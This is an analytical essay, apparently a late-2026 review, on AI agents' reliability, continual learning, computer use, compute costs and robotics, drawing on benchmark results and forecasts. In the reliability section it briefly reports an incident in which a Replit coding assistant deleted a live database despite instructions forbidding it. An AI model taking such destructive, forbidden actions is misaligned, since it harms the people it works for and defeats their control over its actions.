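Fixing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the first worker catches and fixes nine in ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. The ease of catching errors may explain much of the contrast between mathematics and paid work. GPT-6 Astra could spend 17 hours putting the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. When a checker catches every error, a longer task takes more time but is hardly riskier. A bathroom redesign has no such checker, so a misplaced wall stays in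 the plan until a person notices it.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. METR's data suggest otherwise. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore came from something about the task, such as a skill the model lacked, rather than from bad luck.

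When an agent's failures cluster by task, running it several times and keeping the best result rarely helps, though it could if errors were random. But an employer can learn which tasks are safe to delegate, and the agent may be far more dependable on those tasks than it is on average.

The calculation also assumes that every uncorrected error makes the project fail, but many do not. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo does no harm, while a wrong tax deadline can cost a client thousands of dollars. Projects that can tolerate more errors will succeed more often than the table implies. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it treats each step as equally risky. An early mistake can make everything after it worse, as GPT-6 Astra's faulty token limit did in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. The repair rate may also be lower than assumed, because an agent that checks its own work is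 likely to miss the mistakes it was prone to make.

GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also suggest that task length only partly determines whether it succeeds. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. It was less than a fifth, so GPT-5 failed on more short tasks and succeeded on more long ones than a constant error rate would predict.

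### When longer work is no harder

The Center for AI Safety used the Remote Labor Index to test whether the time-horizon method works outside software. The index suited the test because the professionals who did the projects had reported how long each took, and the best models had begun to succeed often enough for analysis. When the Center grouped the projects by these times, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

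Estimating a model's 50% time horizon requires its success rate to fall as tasks get longer and to cross 50% at some length. A model that succeeds on about 16% of projects at every length has no 50% horizon. The Center for AI Safety concluded that many factors besides length determine whether a model succeeds. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game may be quick for a professional but still too hard for AI, while current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

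The finding is limited because even the best model produced only about 38 acceptable projects, which is few to spread over several groups. Human hours also mean something different in the two tests. METR picks tasks that nobody can split into independent pieces, whereas a freelance project can be long because the client wants many similar items, such as five animations of the same earbuds. The flat line therefore shows that the hours people spend on ordinary remote projects are a poor guide to whether AI can do them, not that long chains of dependent steps are easy for AI.

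Success also fell only slightly with task length in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), an analysis of thousands of workers' judgments of AI output on a broader set of labour-market tasks. When success depends so little on length, progress can look very different depending on the measure. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than on METR's chart, but the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Together, these rates imply that doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. On METR's curve for GPT-5, doubling the length would lower it from 80% to about 69%.

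These results weaken forecasts that extend the software trend to all work. If the 50% horizon started at a working week and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month by the middle of 2027 and a working year by the middle of 2028. The forecast that AI will then do most remote jobs assumes that task length is the main obstacle in those jobs. That may well be true in software, but for an architect's model or a piece of music, the obstacle seems to be the kind of work, and the trend on coding tasks doesn't show when AI will overcome it.

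That date could be early or late. If AI fails at transcription because it recognises speech poorly, better speech recognition would make it capable of short and long transcription jobs at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* extrapolates past progress to success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on the tasks it covers, at a quality workers would consider just good enough. This extrapolation at least starts from work across the labour market, but the last few per cent may still be the hardest to achieve.

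### Measuring reliability separately from average success

Two agents can both succeed on 80% of tasks, yet one can be much more useful than the other. One may fail on the same fifth of tasks every time, so its user soon learns not to assign it those, while the other fails at random and without warning. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference in the Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, turned them into 12 metrics, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

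The team used two existing tests. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service with an agent that talks to a user and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team kept only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had verified.

| Dimension | How the team tested it | Change in newer models |
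|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times and compared results, actions and cost | Little; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already coped with faults and new formats; rewording still upset many, with modest gains |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was and compared the answer with the result | Average confidence became more accurate; on GAIA, models got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
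| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues reported safety separately because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. Over 24 months, accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

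One of the metrics, outcome consistency, somewhat understates progress. For each task, it is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. If an older model always failed a hard task and a newer one solves it in two runs out of five, the score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the newer model. This is a reasonable way to keep reliability distinct from ability, but an agent can become more useful while its consistency score stays flat.

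The study also covers only two tests, with one scaffold for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its more persuasive evidence is that the measures improved unevenly. Calibration (how well stated confidence matches the success rate) and safety improved noticeably, but consistency did not. Rabanser and colleagues take the gains in calibration and safety as a sign that developers had trained for them. This unevenness supports the second premise, that the abilities jobs need don't arrive automatically as reasoning improves. It also suggests that developers can improve reliability by working on it directly.

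The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Long tasks depend on it heavily, because an agent that can undo a bad step is only delayed by an error that would otherwise end the task. The survey also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a low failure rate may not reflect most of the risk. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

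How much reliability an employer needs depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a good assistant when someone reviews its work, but working alone it would deliver one bad result in ten. If its confidence ratings identified the results most likely to be wrong, a person could check only those. On GAIA, however, the newest models were no better at this than older ones, so someone would still have to check everything.

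## Learning on the job

AI agents often fail the same tasks every time they try them. A new employee also repeats mistakes, but usually stops once a colleague explains the problem, and needs less help each month. Continual learning is lasting improvement at a job from experience and feedback gained while doing it. Researchers usually add that the learner must keep the useful abilities it already had.

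A language model's abilities sit in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally fix the weights before they release a model, so a model that has handled ten thousand customer requests has the same weights as on its first day. Anything it gains from the work has to go somewhere else. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test that more than 50 professionals helped to write, puts this as a formula:

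(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the surrounding software stores, such as notes, and e for the latest experience. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. When the weights are fixed, only s can improve.

### What each method keeps and loses

Before each reply, a model reads the session so far, so a few early corrections can improve everything after them. That gain disappears when the session ends, and it can fade sooner. Software such as Claude Code condenses a long session into a summary to save space in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment in which this condensing lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave.

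Stored notes last longer. After a task, the agent writes down a lesson and rereads it when a similar task comes up. The notes contain only what the agent noticed and could put into words. The agent also has to find the right note at the right moment and ignore the rest. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) treats choosing which stored skill to use for which task as necessary for preserving what an agent has learned.

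Retrieval software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's policies, and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. This gives the model facts that its training lacked. But the agent's experience doesn't change the documents, so an agent that misreads a refund policy one day will find the same text the next day and may misread it again.

A new training run changes the model's weights, so it can instil habits that no note could describe and that carry over into every later session. It can also damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since 1989. Every update also requires computing equipment and new evaluation and safety testing. A single workplace also produces little training data. A manager might give an editor a few dozen comments a month, and models learn little from each with current training methods.

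Test-time training is a more recent approach in which a system adjusts some of its weights or an adaptive memory using the material it processes while in use. It counts as continual learning only if the adjustments carry over to later work.

### Patel's 2025 argument

In June 2025 Patel argued that nothing available to AI users came close to learning the way an employee does. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

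Patel saw what a model loses between sessions when writing essays with one, passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel told it that and rewrote them. Its suggestions then became good, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned about Patel's style. Claude Code's summaries did not solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

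Patel compared this with learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead gave each student one attempt, then wrote instructions for the next beginner. Patel argued that no instructions, however refined, would let a student play well the first time, and that users could teach a model only through such instructions.

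Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could easily collect data on each task. Patel disagreed and estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He argued that models would do many subtasks fairly well but could not build up the context they would need to work as employees.

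Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Patel thought this plausible because the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier. Such learning would have large effects because copies of one model working in many jobs could pool what they learned.

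### Replies to Patel

Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was very useful and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. The disagreement was about how far existing methods were from human learning. Greenblatt's best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjusting after very few cases. Developers could apply reinforcement learning to AI systems in the same way, though it would currently work worse because of the shortfalls in self-checking and sample efficiency. Greenblatt considered these shortfalls differences of degree. For the podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning (a short extra training run on examples) and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but nobody had packaged this as an easy product.

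Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 AI systems could not match programmers given three hours, and Greenblatt mostly blamed poor agency and confusion. The Remote Labor Index supports this, since a better memory of the client would not have fixed GPT-5.5's misshapen model of a bathroom. Learning may still matter indirectly, because the freelancers on that test presumably acquired much of their skill through years of practice.

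Kokotajlo put even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. The *AI 2027* scenario describes a gradual route to it. Developers retrain their model every week and later every day, on data that increasingly comes from real workplaces. This clumsy fix starts in early 2027, and a better method replaces it by the middle of the year. If a model trained every night on the day's corrections, it would be hard to distinguish retraining from learning on the job.

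Frequent retraining should work best for lessons that many workplaces share, such as how to match invoices to payments. It seems less suited to learning one client's taste in video editing, because there are few examples to learn from and the next client may not share that taste. Kokotajlo's forecast also assumes faster AI research, so it does not depend on retraining alone.

Other critics thought people were underusing the existing tools. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called Patel's version of continual learning a systems problem rather than a learning problem, and expected AI companies to get better at managing a user's files and history during 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested giving the model Patel's past edits at the start of each session. He also suggested writing the reason for an improvement into the code, where the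 model would see it before removing the improvement.

Mowshowitz also doubted the saxophone comparison because a model, unlike a student, can read hundreds of thousands of words of instruction, build its own tools, and start again from exactly the same state as often as its user likes. He added that many employees do not pay for themselves for years, so a hundred hours spent building tools is a small investment by comparison. This reply is weaker for skills that people can't describe or turn into software, which were Patel's main worry.

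### Why companies train skills in one by one

Patel (2025) extended the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying a whole industry of suppliers to build environments where AI models practice skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they couldn't.

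Patel illustrated the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. An employer who hires a person doesn't have to build a training programme for each task.

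The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having thousands of copies learn it separately, and Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers. People similarly go to school before they start work. The macrophage example is harder to answer, because no central training run can cover every laboratory's slides in advance.

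Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### Agents that learn from notes

Researchers spent much of 2026 testing how much AI agents can learn by storing notes. To measure learning, they need to compare an agent that keeps its notes with an identical agent whose memory they wipe before each task. Otherwise a high score may only reflect what the model could already do.

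Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *FinEvo-Bench*, using 120 financial tasks based on real cases. There were six different cases for each of 20 kinds of work, such as reviewing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. The team shuffled the tasks so that an agent did other work between two similar cases. After each task a grader told the agent where it had lost marks, and the agent updated its notes. They ran the same model, Qwen3.7-Max, in four scaffolds, including the memory features of the commercial products Claude Code and Codex.

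| Scaffold | Score with memory wiped | Score with memory kept | Tokens per task, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 89.5 | 765,000 |
| Codex | 71.8 | 91.2 | 688,000 |
| Letta | 73.8 | 91.7 | 504,000 |
| GenericAgent | 74.0 | 83.3 | 218,000 |

On a 100-point scale, the gain was six to nine points larger on the last three cases of each kind than on the first three, as one would expect if experience was accumulating. To learn, Claude Code spent almost four-fifths of its tokens reviewing feedback and updating its notes.

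These are substantial gains from notes alone, on cases the agents had not seen before. But the grader used the same marking scheme for all six cases of each type and pointed out specific faults after each one, so some of the improvement may come from learning the marking scheme. Employees also learn what their manager looks for, but few managers give such detailed feedback after every piece of work.

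Tablan and colleagues tested weaker and stronger feedback on 97 simulated requests to a bank's customer service. The agent tried each one four times and could already search about 700 policy documents. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts. When it received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and could write a note about it, its average rose to 39.7%. Mistral Large, a weaker model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes and 17.0% with corrections. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, it reached 10.3%.

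Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 requests in the first round and 48 in the fourth, so it still failed about half of them after as many as three chances to see the right answer. The notes had no measurable effect on requests the agent had not seen before. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the test, in which each request depends on its own rule. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The feedback in their test was always correct, whereas real feedback is sometimes wrong.

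When Mistral Large read Sonnet 5's notes, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, higher than with its own notes. Unlike human employees, one agent can pass its lessons to every other agent in a company immediately, which partly makes up for how slowly each one learns.

In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), an agent practised ten finance tasks, with feedback after every session, until its work passed all 15 checks. It succeeded on all ten, but the median task took 34.5 sessions and the hardest took 132. The study had no human comparison, but few managers would review the same assignment 34 times. This is the low sample efficiency that Greenblatt described. The agent's eventual success also fits Greenblatt's view that the difference is one of degree.

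*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to how a real job progresses. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and the agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, the agent starts by listing the changes between two versions of a chip design and ends by writing a notice to customers about faults in chips already sold, using what it found along the way. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with one chance to revise after feedback.

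Those scores measure learning less directly than the exam's name suggests. An agent passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and every level it never reaches counts as failed. An agent that learned nothing but had an 80% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 54% of the levels. The exam's designers did not run a version with memory wiped between tasks, and they note that only such a comparison would isolate the value of what an agent retains. In their tests, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 16.8% with OpenClaw, which supports Lambert's claim that much of the problem lies in the software around the model.

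Newer tests examine parts of learning that these scores leave out. *PAST-Bench* (2026) uses control episodes to check whether an agent reuses what it saved from earlier work. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays in which user feedback changes the workplace's rules, so an agent also has to stop following old ones. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists PATH-Bench, which measures how much an agent forgets when unrelated or conflicting tasks come in between.

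### Changing the weights after release

Far fewer published results concern language models whose weights change while they work. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's past attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background while the agent keeps working. Reusing old attempts matters because the agent can't repeat a real situation. Learning by changing the weights carried over better to later tasks, and caused less forgetting, than keeping past experience in the context. This favours Patel's claim that some experience has to go into the weights, but the comparison used a single adversarial task.

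Weight updates have a longer record in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations to test models that predict when machines need maintenance. Bosch could not keep all its old sensor data, so the models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting earlier ones. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. A maintenance model has one job and a clear measure of error, whereas an AI system replacing an office worker would have to add new skills without losing thousands of others.

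Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a variant of the standard training method. He and Javed have a stake in this view because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

Even a working method for learning on the job would be expensive to offer to individuals, because computers run a model efficiently only when many requests share the same weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware fully, and that one person with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing per request. A large company could send enough requests, but a small business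 could not. The extra cost would be much lower if a small add-on to shared weights could store what the model had learned about each customer.

Patel also noted that constant updates would undermine safety checks made only before release. Companies would need ways to stop users from teaching a shared model harmful habits. Both problems give a developer reason to hold back a method that works in the laboratory.

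### How much of the 2025 argument still holds

Patel's complaint that users could not give a model lasting feedback is out of date. Agents now keep corrections between sessions and do better work because of them. Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped cannot be tested, because progress did not stop. But the FinEvo-Bench results weaken the reasoning behind it, since one model with fixed weights gained up to 19 points from notes alone. Even if models had stopped improving, developers could still have built better memory around them.

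The saxophone argument has held up better. Patel repeated it in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, arguing that notes passed from session to session would not let AI do whole jobs as competently as people. The positive results for notes come mostly from finance and customer service, where an expert can write the lesson down as a rule and a grader can identify what went wrong. None of these tests covers visual taste or audience reactions, which Patel wants a video editor to learn. In Epoch AI's test, which did involve taste, Fable 5.1 produced an overloaded chart despite having many examples of the house style.

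The notes may still be enough for many jobs. Much office work follows written procedures, and an agent that remembers a few hundred rules about one employer could do a lot of it. The 2026 tests don't measure how much white-collar work depends on skills that nobody can write down.

Experts already disagreed about timing in 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might be less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, which now looks too early. *Continual Learning Exam* places Codex and Claude Cowork near the bottom of its five-tier scale because fixed rules set by developers still largely determine how these agents store and reuse experience, though the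 agents are beginning to choose what to keep.

Patel's date of 2032 could still prove too late, and Patel has since shortened the forecasts. But that change was not based on a breakthrough in learning on the job, and in late November 2026 Patel maintained that models are still less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

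## Using software, seeing, and physical work

Operating editing software and equipment was the largest group among the video editor's 22 tasks. Most office jobs also take place in programs designed for people with eyes and a mouse. An agent that remembered every correction would still be a poor editor if it couldn't navigate the software. Jobs outside the office also involve seeing and handling real objects.

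### How an agent operates a computer

An AI agent can operate software in two ways. It can write code or send requests directly to another program through an API, a connection between programs, and get the answer back as text. It can also use the screen. The software around the model takes a screenshot, the model picks an action such as clicking a menu or typing a date, and the software carries it out and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model determines that the task is finished. OpenAI built both methods into GPT-5.4, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model is a big step toward autonomous agents*.

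Sending requests directly to an application is usually faster than working through its screen, but a developer has to connect each application separately, and some programs offer no connection at all. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem by moving through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. This is slow because every action takes a screenshot, a round trip to the model and an event in the browser (Raman, *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent*), so a model that clicks the right thing first time saves time and money.

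In June 2025 Patel explained why computer use should be harder to train than text. Language models learned from an enormous amount of free writing on the internet, but nobody had recorded people's screens and clicks on that scale. Patel quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980.

Feedback also arrives late, because nobody can tell whether an attempt at a two-hour computer task worked until it ends. One copy of a model could finish 12 such attempts in a day, compared with 288 at a five-minute mathematics problem. Developers can run many copies at once, but they pay for the computing, and screenshots take more of it than text does. A single result after hundreds of clicks also does little to show which click was wrong.

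Patel added that simple ideas take a long time to get working. Training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds easy, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Patel acknowledged that text might already have taught models a lot about how interfaces work, or that models could write their own practice programs.

### A small firm's taxes

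Patel's example of a job for such an agent was preparing a small business's taxes, which has roughly four stages:

1. Search email, online orders, chat messages and various websites for receipts.
2. Work out what is missing, then email suppliers and customers for the invoices and chase anyone who doesn't reply.
3. Decide which purchases were business expenses, and ask the owner about borderline cases.
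4. Fill in Form 1040, the US income tax return, and send it to the tax authority.

Filling in the form is probably the easiest part for AI, because the boxes and rules are explicit. Finding missing invoices is harder, because an agent that overlooks one supplier's website still produces a return that looks complete. The invoices may also take days to arrive, so the agent has to come back to the job several times without losing track of it.

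Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken told Patel in 2025 that they expected agents to do this reliably by the end of 2026. Patel bet against them and gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do the job as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He thought computer use in 2025 was about as advanced as language had been with GPT-2, and that doing the taxes would take the equivalent of GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. Kokotajlo, who usually expects AI to progress much faster, largely agreed. He thought the milestone roughly matched the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, which he then expected in early 2028.

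When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstrations included filling in a Form 1040, the last stage of preparing a tax return. This fits Patel's prediction so far, which was that models would give impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but still couldn't handle a week-long project from start to finish. The Anthropic researchers' forecast has less than a month left to come true, which looks unlikely given current test scores.

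### Where computer use stands

AI has passed people on short computer tasks. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent at 90.2%. Scores are much lower on newer tests that require more steps.

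| Test | What counts as success | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Completing a short desktop task | Best agent 90.2%; people 72.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Share of a task's checkpoints passed | Claude Fable 5.1 77.9%; GPT-6 Astra 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | Passing every checkpoint | Claude Fable 5.1 41.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | GPT-6 Astra 59.3%; GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points higher |
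| AutomationBench | Business workflows, passing every check | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%; Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% |

The two OSWorld 2.0 scores for Fable 5.1 are the most useful for judging the taxes forecast. They come from the same run, so they can be compared with each other. Steel.dev, which tracks agents' results, notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for this run, which means the scores can't be compared with other systems'. The model earned more than three-quarters of the available credit but fully completed well under half the tasks. The strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). A tax return missing one income source would fail by that standard, and the tax authority would also consider it wrong.

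Scores are rising quickly, though. On AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% in November. OpenAI's score rose from 18.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% with GPT-6 Astra, which the company credits to targeted training for professional environments.

The OpenAI figures bear on the second premise, that the abilities jobs need don't arrive automatically as reasoning improves. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure that combines several tests, at 60.9 and 61.2. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the index but ten points below GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench. A model can clearly have a higher general score than another but weaker office skills. However, GPT-6 Astra was also much better than its predecessor at research mathematics, so better reasoning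 may explain some of its gain in office skills.

Vision has improved too. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a screenshot, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% to 92.7% between the same two models. On a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, OpenAI's score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1.

This probably helps explain a large jump on the Remote Labor Index, the freelance test full of visual work. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 two months earlier. That is about 99 acceptable projects out of 240, compared with about 38 for July's best model. AI still fails on most of the projects, but a forecast based on the July figure would already be badly out of date.

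### Moravec's paradox

The best-known pattern in what is hard for machines is that tasks people find easy can be the hardest to give a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, observing that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, while giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible.

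Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do both without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find algebra hard because evolution has had little time to make them good at it, so a machine doesn't need to be very powerful to outdo them at it.

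The paradox describes many cases well, but there are reasons not to treat it as a law. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as sorting a short list of names, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. People discussing the paradox rarely mention such tasks, so the pattern looks stronger than it is. A proper test would pick tasks without regard to how well machines do them, then check whether machines do worse on the ones people find easy.

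A rival explanation is that machines learn fastest where they have plenty of data and a quick way to check results. Children learn to talk without effort, yet language was one of the first broad human abilities that AI mastered, because the internet supplied the text. If evolution determines the order in which AI gains abilities, physical work should resist automation for a long time, but if data does, physical skills could arrive quickly once developers find enough data or a way to manage with less.

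### Erdil's estimate of the computing needed

In April 2025, Erdil used the paradox to argue that AI's cost advantage shrinks as its tasks become more human. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which the brain did not evolve to do. Erdil put their advantage at only 1,000 times for translation, and at less than 10 times for agentic work like that done by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Reasoning models and agents also generate a lot of text for each answer or action, which raises their cost.

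AI systems still learn less from each example than people do. Erdil therefore expected that, to automate all remote work, they would at first need at least as much computing as the brains of the people now doing it. From this came a rough date:

1. If chip prices keep falling as they have, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.
2. Spending $10 trillion a year, which Erdil called generous, would then buy 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year.
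3. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the world's data centres could do about 10^26 FLOP per second.
4. If one brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, eight billion brains do about 10^25.

By then, data centres would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could do only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, less than a two-thousandth of the brains' total.

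Erdil calculated that in 2025 AI was earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard NVIDIA chip, or its equivalent, which is roughly the world's economic output per person. AI's earnings per chip had not grown since the launch of ChatGPT, although the models had improved enormously. Erdil was answering the objection that AI workers have advantages people lack, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. Those advantages already existed when AI was earning this little.

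The 20-year date is sensitive to the choice of threshold. If computing grew steadily from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 by 2045, it would double about every 17 months and match all human brains around 2040. But most people are children, retired or in jobs that aren't remote. If one person in ten did remote work, the threshold would be ten times lower and computing would pass it around 2035. The estimate of 10^15 for one brain is uncertain too, and each factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by four or five years.

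Prices in late 2026 support Erdil's point that AI is no longer vastly cheaper than people on difficult work. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, or about $35 an hour. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index charged an average of about $22 an hour. At those rates, the model is cheaper only if its 45 minutes of work would take a freelancer at least an hour and a quarter. On the longer desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, an agent from Simular cost $15.70 per task and passed every checkpoint on only 28% of them.

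However, costs are falling much faster than chip prices. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds that it finished 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI cut its main token prices by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as the model using fewer tokens.

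Erdil's calculation extrapolates chip prices and assumes that AI will use computing about as efficiently as the brain does. Erdil admitted that nobody knew whether it would, and the 2026 figures suggest that software can change the answer within months. But those figures don't refute the claim that AI's advantage is smallest on the tasks it has just learned.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough check on such tasks. In July, Fable 5's computing could have cost up to $950 per acceptable project, compared with about $630 for a professional. With the same $150 budget per project, Fable 5.2 would cost at most about $360 per acceptable project, which is cheaper than a professional, but by less than a factor of two.

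### Robots in 2026

Robots have long been the best evidence for Moravec's paradox, and they improved unusually fast in the second half of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. On its index, relative capability grew 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. These multiples measure how often one policy beats another, so they don't mean robots became nine times as useful.

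On five robotics benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy succeeded at least four times out of five on 25% of the tasks in August and 43% by November. Playground still describes robots as slow and most tasks on real robots as unsolved.

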